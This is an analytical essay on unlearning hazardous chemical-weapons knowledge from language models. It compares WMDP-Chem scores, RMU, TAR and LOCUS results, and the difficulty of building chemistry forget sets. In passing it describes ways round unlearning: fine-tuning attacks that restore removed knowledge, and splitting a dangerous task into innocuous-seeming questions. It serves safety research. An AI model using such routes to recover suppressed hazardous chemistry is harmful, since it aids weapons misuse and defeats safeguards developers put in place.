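A model can use knowledge to pick the right answer even when it sees only the choices. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge. The tool therefore counts a shortcut only if models pick the right answer without seeing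 the question and fail to reconstruct it.

The same could happen in chemistry. A model that recognises the four compounds in the answer choices may be able to infer the question, using knowledge that unlearning ought to remove. Fewer than 405 of the biology questions therefore probably have real shortcuts. Running WMDP-Chem with only the answer choices would take a few minutes per model and give a first estimate for chemistry.

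### Is there still too little to remove?

In 2024, there was some truth in the idea that models knew too little hazardous chemistry for unlearning to show much.

Several open models now score well above even GPT-4's result from that year. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported WMDP-Chem scores for a range of open-weight models.

| Model | When reported | WMDP-Chem | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
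| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | 45.8 | 20.8 |
| Yi-34B | 2024 | 58.6 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| Beam | November 2026 | 62.4 | 37.4 |
| Kimi K3 | November 2026 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | November 2026 | 78.2 | 53.2 |

The comparison is fairly direct because Reflection AI used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues. The model gets a question and four choices, with no worked examples, and its answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. It can't reason before answering, so the recent scores may understate what these models can do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, whose tests allowed reasoning, gives 76.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 73.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

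Scores haven't risen for every model. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, has about 500 billion weights but scores slightly below GPT-4's 2024 result. The lowest score in the comparison was 58.6%. The questions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them during training. Part of the increase could therefore come from memorised answers, which would be weak evidence of wider knowledge of hazardous chemistry.

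Even so, having little to remove is no longer a good reason to leave chemistry out. GLM-5.3 is further above chance in chemistry than Llama-3-8B-Instruct was in biology when Tamirisa and colleagues ran their experiments, and nobody thought that biology score was too low to be worth reducing. Higher starting scores also make estimates of the share removed more precise. If unlearning lowered GLM-5.3's chemistry score to 27.5%, the standard error of that share would be about 4 points, compared with 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

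## Is hazardous chemistry made of ordinary chemistry?

Hazardous chemistry is largely made of ordinary chemistry, but unlearning may still be able to remove the part that matters for misuse. The reactions used to make toxic agents mostly belong to types that chemistry students learn, so unlearning those types would make a model worse at all chemistry. If unlearning removed only the details specific to an agent, the model would keep its ordinary chemistry and might still be of little use to a novice. Measurements inside three small models suggest that hazardous chemistry is about as separable from general knowledge as hazardous biology. The direct test is to compare a model's ordinary chemistry scores before and after chemistry unlearning, but none of the three papers that tried such unlearning reports this comparison.

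### The argument from ordinary reactions

Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the loss of general ability, but they did not explain why the loss would be large. One plausible explanation has four premises:

1. Making a toxic agent relies on types of reaction that every chemist learns.
2. A language model stores these reaction types as general knowledge, and uses the same knowledge for medicines, dyes and plastics.
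3. Removing that knowledge would therefore damage all of the model's chemistry.
4. Removing only what is specific to the agent would leave most of the ability to make it.

If all four are true, a developer can choose only between unlearning that does great damage and unlearning that does little good.

A reaction type is a rule about groups of atoms, so it applies to many molecules that contain them. Acetylation, for example, attaches a small cluster of atoms called an acetyl group to another molecule. It turns salicylic acid into aspirin, a different starting material into paracetamol, and the cellulose in wood pulp into a plastic for spectacle frames. A student who has learned the rule can often predict the product for a molecule that no textbook mentions.

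A model that unlearned acetylation would do worse on all three products. If it unlearned only how to make aspirin, it could probably infer the synthesis from aspirin's structure, where the acetyl group is easy to spot. But it could not infer from the acetylation rule that aspirin relieves pain, how much a patient can safely take, or how a factory removes impurities.

### How much of the hazard is reactions?

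The claim that the reactions are ordinary seems broadly right, but a chemical weapon involves more than reactions. Li and colleagues divide the process into five stages: obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, and deployment. Only 78 of the 408 questions in WMDP-Chem are about synthesis.

The argument also applies to some stages other than synthesis, because they rely on ordinary science that a model needs for harmless work. Chemists purify and analyse medicines with standard laboratory methods, and deployment depends partly on basic physical properties such as density.

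But another 56 questions, or 14% of the test, concern obtaining materials and avoiding detection. Much of the knowledge they test is about suppliers, regulations and security checks. A model could lose it and still explain how to make aspirin or paint.

Practical knowledge is harder to classify. A reaction type describes what happens under suitable conditions, but finding those conditions for a particular molecule often takes trial and error. Li and colleagues point out that reactions needing careful control are much harder to carry out without a proper laboratory. General principles help with these problems but rarely solve them fully.

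### Does a model use the same knowledge for both?

Comparisons between models seem at first to show that hazardous knowledge rests on general knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability, found that more capable models know much more of the hazardous material in WMDP. The four models that Li and colleagues tested fit this pattern, ranking in the same order on MMLU, the general exam, as on WMDP-Chem.

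Ranking the models by WMDP-Bio gives the same order, however, and RMU removed most of Zephyr-7B's measurable hazardous biology knowledge while lowering its MMLU score by only one point. Two kinds of knowledge can grow together because both depend on a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so their growing together doesn't mean that removing one will damage the other.

A model that knew no reaction types would almost by definition be bad at chemistry, but unlearning doesn't have to remove that knowledge in every context. RMU mainly disrupts a model's activations when the text looks hazardous. After RMU for chemistry, a model might use acetylation correctly in a question about aspirin but fail to apply any reaction type in a question about a weapon.

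Anyone who could ask for the knowledge in harmless terms could still get it. A trained chemist could split a dangerous task into questions that never mention its purpose. A novice would find this much harder, because choosing the right questions requires much of the knowledge the novice lacks. This kind of unlearning would therefore mainly obstruct novices, who also have the most to gain from a model's help.

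### How much protection does a missing step give?

Removing the agent-specific details can take away most of the ability even if most of the knowledge remains, because a ten-step procedure fails if one essential step is wrong. The remaining premise, that most of the ability is left, confuses how much knowledge remains with what someone can do with it.

Suppose unlearning removes two agent-specific steps, and the model can infer each one from general chemistry with probability p. If the two inferences are independent, the model restores both with probability

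p × p = p²

With more missing steps, the exponent grows. This table gives the chance of restoring all of them.

| Chance of inferring each step | One step removed | Two steps removed | Five steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 59% |

Suppose a model has lost two steps of a synthesis and can work out each one independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, the removal stops the model three times out of four, however many other steps it still knows. At p = 0.9, the model still succeeds about four times out of five. Protection therefore depends more on how easily the model can work out what is missing than on how much is missing.

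The calculation is too optimistic if the inferences are not independent. A model that has worked out one step may be more likely to work out the other. In the extreme case, where it always works out both steps or neither, its chance of restoring the procedure at p = 0.5 is 50% instead of 25%.

It is also too optimistic if the user can try again. With three independent attempts at each step and p = 0.5, the chance of at least one right answer is 87.5% for each step and 77% for both. But the user has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. An expert may be able to do that from the chemistry alone, while a novice would have to test the answers in practice, which takes materials and time and may be dangerous. An expert who can fill the gaps and check the results also needs the model less.

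No experiment described here measures p for chemistry. A WMDP-Chem score is not a substitute, because it measures only how often an intact model picks the right answer from four choices. Reflection AI cautions that differences in such scores do not directly establish differences in the practical ability to misuse chemistry.

Researchers could estimate p safely with harmless compounds. They could train a model on chemistry text that leaves out only how to make a certain group of dyes, then ask it for the missing steps. If the model usually got them right, removing agent-specific facts would be unlikely to protect much against that model. A model that reasons better should be able to infer more from the same general principles, so removal that works on today's small models could become less useful on stronger ones, even if it deletes the same facts.

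### Is biology really different?

Much of the biology that researchers try to remove consists of specific facts about organisms. One sample question from Li and colleagues is about which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growing in cell cultures. A student couldn't derive the answer from a general understanding of mutation, because it depends on the details of one virus. Someone had to find it by experiment. In chemistry, a student who knows the reaction type can often predict how two unfamiliar molecules will react.

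There is good evidence that small models cannot infer such facts from general biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained models without documents about biological threats, and these models did no better than chance on hazardous biology when the prompts didn't list the answer choices. The models had read plenty of ordinary biology, so they should have scored higher if that were enough to infer the missing facts.

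The p in the calculation above was close to zero for the biology in that test, though larger models might infer more. The same experiment in chemistry would be a strong test of the argument from ordinary reactions, which predicts that a model filtered this way would keep much of its hazardous chemistry.

Still, the contrast between the subjects is easy to exaggerate. Biology also has general methods, such as growing cells and copying DNA, that serve medicine as well as weapons. Of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, 228 concern viral vectors, which are viruses that researchers modify to carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has major benefits for gene therapy, but they included it because they thought the public would gain little from wide access to it. Another category covers reverse genetics, a set of methods for reconstructing viruses. These methods apply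 to many pathogens, just as one type of reaction can produce many compounds.

Chemistry includes many particular facts. Chemists often can't predict from general rules exactly how poisonous a new compound will be, so they have to rely on measurements. Chemical weapons programmes also have a history, which a model could presumably lose without getting worse at helping to make medicines. Li and colleagues used this kind of history as their example of what a model can safely unlearn in biology.

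Biology unlearning damaged knowledge that has both hazardous and harmless uses. RMU removed almost all of Zephyr-7B's introductory virology, which developers could tolerate because relatively few users need virology and the model kept most of its college biology. If chemistry unlearning were equally imprecise, it might damage organic synthesis, which many more people use, including chemists who develop drugs and plastics. The two subjects may therefore differ more in how many people need the lost knowledge than in how much hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. That would justify some of the caution about chemistry, but it would not make hazardous chemistry technically harder to remove.

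### What LOCUS found inside the models

The LOCUS experiments offer the most direct evidence on whether hazardous and general knowledge are entangled. Das and Roy measured the overlap between the directions in a model's activations that mark hazardous questions and the directions the model uses for harmless text.

The hazardous directions came from LOCUS's second stage, which subtracts the activations for a harmless question from those for its hazardous partner. The general-use directions came from running 2,048 harmless examples through the model and keeping the directions that accounted for 95% of the variation, up to 64.

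If there are r hazardous directions, the overlap is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r

where the θs are the angles between the two sets, matched up so that the closest directions come first. An overlap of 0 means that the hazardous directions are at right angles to everything in the general-use set. An overlap of 1 means that they lie entirely within it.

Suppose activations have two numbers, general use occupies only the first, and the single hazardous direction is (0.6, 0.8). Its overlap with general use is 0.6², or 0.36, so an edit that leaves general use untouched can still act on the other 0.64.

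Across the three subjects and three models, the overlap ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32. Das and Roy discuss only this range and do not single out chemistry. Even if chemistry were at the top of the range, about two thirds of its hazardous directions, measured this way, would lie outside general use.

The overlap is still well above chance. Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 numbers at the relevant points, so a random direction would have an average overlap of at most 64/4,096, or 1.6%, with the general-use set. Some of the excess is expected, because a model's activations tend to vary along a limited number of directions whatever the text. Das and Roy's conclusion that hazardous and general knowledge are partly entangled seems fair.

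They also measured the overlap between the hazardous directions for different subjects. Depending on the model, chemistry overlapped with biology by 0.094 to 0.104 and with cybersecurity by 0.088 to 0.097. The small difference is a little surprising, given how much chemistry biology involves. One explanation is that the subtraction had already removed most of the science that the subjects share.

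A second set of measurements, from Das and Roy's activation-swapping tests, concerns where in the model the hazardous capability is located. The table gives the percentage of the total effect that came from the top fifth of components. If the effect were spread evenly, every figure would be 20%.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 44.8 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 42.1 | 43.5 | 41.7 |
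| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 39.8 | 41.2 | 40.5 |

Chemistry is about as concentrated as biology. The two subjects differ by at most 1.3 points, less than the three or four points by which repeated runs typically varied.

Removing chemistry also damaged the models' general ability about as much as removing biology did. After LOCUS removed only chemistry, the models kept 96.1%, 95.3% and 95.7% of their general ability, in the order of the table. After it removed only biology, they kept 96.2%, 95.4% and 95.8%.

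These results count against strong entanglement. If hazardous chemistry consisted mainly of knowledge that a model uses everywhere, its directions should overlap heavily with general use, its effect should be spread more thinly than biology's, and removing it should reduce general ability more. Das and Roy found no sign of any of these patterns.

### Why this evidence is not decisive

The main weakness is the choice of harmless text. Das and Roy do not describe their general-use examples as chemistry. Directions for any specialised subject, including harmless organic chemistry, might overlap only slightly with those for ordinary prose. A low overlap with general text therefore does not show how much hazardous chemistry shares with the chemistry of medicines. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement with chemistry textbooks as the harmless text to find out.

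Pairing questions creates another problem. Suppose the first number in an activation reflects reaction chemistry and the second reflects hazard. A hazardous question might produce (5, 2) and its harmless partner (5, −1). The difference, (0, 3), contains no reaction chemistry, even though the model may need reaction chemistry to answer either question. Because both questions in a pair cover the same topic, subtracting one from the other largely cancels their shared chemistry before anyone measures the overlap.

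This helps someone designing an unlearning method, because the aim is to edit only what distinguishes hazardous chemistry from other chemistry. LOCUS lowered chemistry scores substantially, which gives some support to the idea that removing a small, specific part of a model can make it fail on hazardous questions. But its last stage also trained the models directly to fail on those questions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the edited directions.

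The measurements of concentration have a similar limitation, because a few components could account for much of a model's hazardous chemistry and also be essential for ordinary chemistry. Das and Roy did not test how much ordinary chemistry depends on the components they found.

### The missing chemistry test

The simplest way to settle much of this is to test a model on ordinary chemistry before and after chemistry unlearning. MMLU already has about 300 high-school and college chemistry questions. With a score near 50%, the standard error on that many questions is about three points, so a loss as large as the one in virology would be easy to detect.

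None of the three papers with chemistry unlearning experiments reports these scores. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude subjects related to the target from their retained-knowledge score, and Pan and Wang combine all 57 subjects into one score, which would hide most of a loss in chemistry.

Das and Roy come closest, because one of their five general tests is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Qwen3-8B's score on it fell from 59.2% to 56.6% after LOCUS, a relative loss of 4.4%, compared with 3.7% on MMLU. For the other two models, the losses on the two tests differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. LOCUS therefore did not reduce general science knowledge much more than other knowledge. But Das and Roy do not separate these results by the subject removed, and school science covers far more than chemistry.

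*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists several more specialised tests, including ChemEval, which tests foundational knowledge at several levels, and MoleculeQA, which covers the structure and properties of molecules. It also lists ChemSafetyBench, which has over 30,000 items on whether models handle hazardous chemical knowledge responsibly. ChemSafetyBench would be a poor choice here, because a model that had lost all its chemistry knowledge might still score well on it.

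The most informative questions would apply common reaction types to harmless compounds, for example by asking what forms when a chemist acetylates an unfamiliar molecule. Researchers should mention toxic substances in some of the questions and not in others, since RMU's damage in biology depended heavily on the surrounding text. An industrial safety officer would need the model to answer both kinds correctly.

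Biology is a rough benchmark for the results. When RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology, the model lost 11% in college biology. A similar loss in college chemistry would mean that ordinary reaction knowledge mostly survives, and that the fear of ruining a model's chemistry was exaggerated. If accuracy in college chemistry fell nearly as far as accuracy on WMDP-Chem, Li and colleagues would have been right to hesitate.

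## Is there too little text about specific chemical agents, or is it too scattered?

There is enough text about hazardous chemistry to unlearn from. Tamirisa and colleagues gathered a forget set and used it to bring a model's WMDP-Chem score close to chance. The relevant passages may be so scattered that a good forget set is hard to build, but most of the evidence on scattered text comes from other subjects. The more obvious problem is access, because that chemistry forget set is private, and Li and colleagues, who supplied forget sets for biology and cybersecurity, describe none for chemistry.

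### Scarcity and diffusion

Text about a chemical agent is scarce if few documents discuss the agent. It is scattered if many documents each say only a little about it, across sources such as toxicology papers, patents, industrial manuals, war histories and arms-control reports.

If a fact about an agent appears in only ten documents, a model may never learn it, because recall depends strongly on how often a fact appears in the training data. If the model does learn it, a developer has only ten passages to use for unlearning, and training on so few may suppress their wording without removing the fact.

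Now suppose that 1,000 documents contain the fact, each in one sentence out of 200. The model can easily learn it. But a forget set made of whole documents would be 99.5% other material, and RMU would disrupt the model's processing of all of it. A forget set made of only the relevant sentences would avoid this, but someone would have to identify them first. A method that suppresses only the passages it trains on would also leave whatever the model had learned from any sentences they missed.

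| | If the text is scarce | If the text is diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before unlearning | Little | Possibly a lot |
| Methods that suppress particular passages | Too few passages to generalise from | Knowledge from missed passages survives |
| RMU | Too few passages to represent the subject | Low scores, but damage to neighbouring subjects |
| Filtering before training | Cheap, with few documents to remove | Misses passages or discards much harmless text |

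The chemistry results don't fit well with the idea that there is too little text about specific chemical agents. Several open models now score above 75% on WMDP-Chem, and RMU worked at least as well on chemistry as on biology. The idea that the text is too scattered fits only partly. Min Posterior, which lowers the probability of particular passages, failed on chemistry, but LLMU also trains against particular passages and did almost as well as RMU.

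WMDP-Chem scores, however, are weak evidence of what a model knows about any single agent. A model could score well on basic science and explosives while knowing almost nothing about a rare agent. Text about some agents may therefore still be scarce, but then the model has less knowledge of them to remove.

### How often do chemical agents appear in training text?

*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on searching the training data of language models, gives a rough measurement by counting the names of substances linked to chemical weapons in several languages. The counts are exceptionally high for widely known compounds, and most of the mentions have nothing to do with making weapons. Hydrogen cyanide, for example, is a poison gas but also a common industrial chemical. Rare names clearly associated with weapons also appear, with substantial counts in languages other than English.

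Text about the common compounds seems to be scattered rather than scarce. Searching for their names would return a huge amount of harmless text, which would make a poor forget set. For the rare compounds, an English-only search would miss some of the text. But the number of times a name appears doesn't show how much a reader could learn from the surrounding passages, since a treaty's list of banned substances, for example, names many agents without explaining them.

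Biology has a similar problem, because words associated with biological threats also appear in plenty of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from hazardous biology papers, then searched training data for documents containing at least two of them. This flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training. A classifier then assessed the content of the flagged documents and classified nearly half as harmless, leaving 4.96%. Repeating both steps for chemistry would show whether its text is more scattered, but the first step requires a collection of hazardous chemistry papers to take the terms from.

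A classifier can also find chemical weapons text without a list of names. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used one to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data at Anthropic. Models trained on the remaining text lost 33% of their above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities and kept their useful abilities. That figure isn't split by type of weapon, so it doesn't show how well the classifier found chemistry text. Still, a developer could use the chemistry text that such a classifier removes as a forget set.

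### What scattered text does to unlearning

Songs show in unusual detail how widely text can be scattered across documents. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched training data for the words of songs and books. In one collection, five-word matches covered 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and the matching text came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, they found lines from the song in a newspaper report on a flash mob, a sandwich review and a file of computer code. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd matched text from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

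They then tried to stop six models from reproducing 50 chosen works, using passages found by keyword search as the forget set. On average, the models could reproduce 21.4% fewer passages from the chosen works and 23.4% fewer from works they were meant to keep. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drops were 28.9% and 51.2%.

The difficulty lies partly in the unlearning methods, so a perfect search for the right text would not have solved it. When Jha and colleagues trained models to unlearn the exact passages used in the test, the models could reproduce almost none of the chosen works, but they also could no longer reproduce many passages from other works, and some lost general ability.

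Toxicologists and historians describe the same agent in different words, whereas a song has one correct wording, so a search for matching words would probably find even less of the relevant chemistry. But a method that disrupts a whole subject, such as RMU, may not need to find every passage.

### Where the biology and cybersecurity text came from

Li and colleagues took the 24,453 documents in their biology forget set from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and included papers they had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. Because the forget set and the test share sources, the test score should be unusually easy to lower in biology.

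The cybersecurity text came from searching the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass". Mixtral-8x7B rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail it gave about attacks, and only passages that scored 9 or more were kept. This process doesn't depend on the sources of the test questions, so there was less reason to expect the text to match the test.

*SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, checks whether any of the longer words in each question's correct answer appears in the forget set. It finds a match for 92.9% of biology questions and 46.1% of cybersecurity questions.

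Both figures are too high because a passage can share a word with an answer without containing related knowledge. One answer about Windows passwords matched a passage about phone memory only because "special" appears inside "specially". Of the first five cybersecurity matches, only one involved related knowledge. From this, *SHRED* estimates that a model could have learned the answers to roughly 10–15% of the questions from the forget set. Five matches are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the forget set clearly misses much of what the test covers.

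SHRED, which targets what a model learned from the text itself, lowered WMDP-Cyber scores by only 3 to 5 points, whereas RMU had removed most of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy with the same kind of text. RMU must therefore have disrupted a lot of cybersecurity knowledge that wasn't in the forget set, which is consistent with the heavy damage it did to the model's knowledge of ordinary computer security.

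RMU can apparently work with text that covers only part of the subject, which makes a chemistry forget set easier to build. But if RMU reaches the missing parts by disrupting everything that resembles the forget set, it will probably also disrupt some knowledge of ordinary chemistry.

### The private chemistry set

Tamirisa and colleagues describe their private chemistry forget set in a single sentence, without giving its size, sources or selection method. They describe the data for the other subjects much more fully. For cybersecurity, they collected slightly over 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions. For biology, they trained TAR on text about cell biology and a set of biology problems, and reserved the hazardous papers from Li and colleagues for testing. They cut these papers into 598,933 samples of about 188 words each, or roughly 110 million words in total.

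Some of the biology attacks used these held-back papers. Tamirisa and colleagues could not find an "equally high quality" second set for chemistry or cybersecurity, so the tests in those fields were milder because they included no such attacks. A real attacker would probably use text that the defender had not used.

But this explains only part of TAR's better result on chemistry. The missing runs were two of the 26 biology attacks. If both had fully restored the model's biology score, they would account for 3.3 points of the 7.1-point average rise. The other 24 attacks would still have raised the biology score by about four points on average, whereas the chemistry score fell slightly.

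Another weakness is that TAR used the same harmless text as its retain set for all three subjects. This text mixed biology-related passages with general instructions and answers, and none of it was chosen to protect ordinary chemistry. No score for ordinary chemistry was published either, so TAR could have badly damaged the model's knowledge of it without anyone noticing.

Outsiders can't repeat the chemistry experiment or test a new method on the same text. Another group could collect its own text, but if its results were worse, nobody could tell whether the method or the text was the cause. Tamirisa and colleagues did release code and models. If these include the chemistry models, other researchers can at least test how much ordinary chemistry knowledge those models retain.

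### A poor forget set can still give a low score

The quality of the text can affect how much unlearning damages unrelated abilities. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, used the competition write-ups to unlearn cybersecurity from Mistral-7B with RMU. The model's WMDP-Cyber score fell from 41.5% to 27.0%, but its score on school-level maths problems also fell, from 50.2% to 4.5%. With the GitHub text from Li and colleagues, RMU lowered the WMDP-Cyber score to 24.4% and left the maths score at 48.2%.

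The damage did not show up on MMLU, where the model scored 59.7% after training on the write-ups, almost exactly its original score. Tamirisa and colleagues relied on MMLU to check what their models had kept, so their good result for RMU on chemistry doesn't rule out a similar loss, though there may not have been one. The damage also depends on the unlearning method. When Zhu and colleagues used representation rerouting (RR), which turns activations on forget text away from their original direction, the GitHub text did even more damage than the write-ups, and the maths score fell to 3.7%.

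### How much text does unlearning need?

RMU needs little text. Zhu and colleagues ran it for 50 or 100 steps with four passages at a time, each at most 512 tokens long. That is at most 400 passages, or about 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. With the expert-selected biology papers, this lowered Llama-3-8B's WMDP-Bio score from 71.0% to 27.8%. The full set of papers is several hundred times larger than that.

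A chemistry forget set of a few hundred good passages might therefore be enough, and only an extreme shortage of text would make it impossible to collect that many. It is harder to find passages that represent the subject and aren't mostly ordinary chemistry, but a small team with a chemist could probably do it.

Koh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also included cybersecurity in their experiments, even though its forget set was a poor match for the test. The lack of any text to download is therefore a better explanation for the small number of chemistry experiments than poor data is.

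### Why publishing chemistry text is difficult

Even the WMDP questions needed careful review before publication. Li and colleagues had extra experts screen the biology and chemistry questions, and outside lawyers helped them check the benchmark against two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, while the Export Administration Regulations include goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. These rules can restrict technical information as well as physical goods, although they largely exempt information that is already public.

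A forget set is harder to publish safely than a list of questions. Each question tests one fact, and the writers can avoid the most dangerous facts, but a forget set has to contain enough explanation to represent the hazardous subject. Even if every passage is already public, collecting them saves an attacker the work of searching. If chemistry text is scattered, a forget set would be harder to build and also riskier to publish, because it would save an attacker more searching.

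This concern is reasonable, but Li and colleagues found ways to share text in the other two subjects. Researchers have to register for access to the biology papers. The cybersecurity filter was designed to favour passages with clear instructions for attacks. Li and colleagues' account of the review doesn't suggest that chemistry was more sensitive than biology, so a chemistry set with similar access controls seems possible. It would need stricter checks if it included anything beyond published research.

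### Forget sets written by a model

A language model can write the forget set, which avoids the search for scattered passages. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into ten areas, then listed 20 topics in each area for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level, for a total of 800 topics. It wrote five short textbook chapters on each topic, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

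The experiments tested this method on biology, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, but not on chemistry. For comparison, they also used GPT-4o-mini to pick relevant passages from large general text collections and, separately, to list key facts without the textbook structure. Some of the biology results follow.

| Forget set | RMU, Llama-3-8B: WMDP-Bio | RR, Mistral-7B: WMDP-Bio | RR, Mistral-7B: MMLU | RR, Mistral-7B: college biology |
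|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 72.9 |
| Expert-selected papers | 27.8 | 28.0 | 59.4 | 69.7 |
| Model-written textbook | 49.2 | 31.8 | 47.7 | 56.7 |
| Passages from general text | 56.7 | 37.5 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Model-written key facts | 71.2 | 37.5 | 58.6 | 67.8 |

The expert-selected papers did best in both experiments, but the textbook was a fair substitute in some other cases. With RMU on Mistral-7B, the textbook and the papers both lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 30.9%. With RR on Llama-3-8B, the textbook removed less of the hazardous biology knowledge than the papers but preserved much more college biology. Zhu and colleagues' claim that the textbooks are comparable to expert-selected text is therefore somewhat optimistic for biology, where the result depends heavily on the model and method.

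The passages from general text are the closest parallel to collecting scattered chemistry. In the RR experiment, unlearning with these passages removed less knowledge of hazardous biology than unlearning with the papers, and it reduced college biology scores to chance. Diffusion would produce this result if the forget set contained too much ordinary material, but the passages may also have been poor forget data for other reasons.

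The choice of text may also help explain why Max Entropy failed on chemistry. Zhu and colleagues' version of this method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's WMDP-Bio score from 72.8% to 47.1% with the expert-selected papers, but had almost no effect with any of the three substitutes. The private chemistry text may have matched its test less closely than the biology papers did theirs. If so, RMU would have succeeded because it is less sensitive to the match. This is speculative, since the two groups used different settings.

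Half of the chemistry textbook's 800 topics would be for schoolchildren, and text about chemical weapons written for them would probably be mostly ordinary chemistry. Researchers could drop the lower levels, but the text would be less varied. In biology, removing the steps that made the text more varied made unlearning worse overall, while in cybersecurity it made little difference. GPT-4o-mini might also refuse to write about the hazardous details, leaving only the general science that a developer wants to keep.

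A model can sometimes write the text for its own unlearning. Mistral-7B's textbooks worked about as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, though Llama-3-8B did worse with its own biology textbook. This could make publication easier, because a research group could share the instructions for generating a chemistry forget set without sharing the text. Scarce text also becomes less of a problem, because a model can generate text about the agents it has learned a lot about and has less to forget about the others. The generated text would still miss some knowledge, since a model may be able to select a correct answer that it would never write unprompted.

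### Training on the test questions

Das and Roy avoided needing a chemistry forget set by training on most of the WMDP-Chem questions and testing on the rest. A language model wrote the harmless partner questions, and they checked a random 10% by hand. Their results suggest that a few hundred questions can be enough to lower the score without a collection of hazardous passages.

The questions are public and have already passed the safety review, so other researchers can repeat this approach. But their writers deliberately avoided the most dangerous material, so a developer has to hope that unlearning extends beyond the facts in the questions. Unlike biology, chemistry has no private questions for checking this. A few dozen private questions written by different chemists would be a more demanding test than the 82 that Das and Roy set aside.
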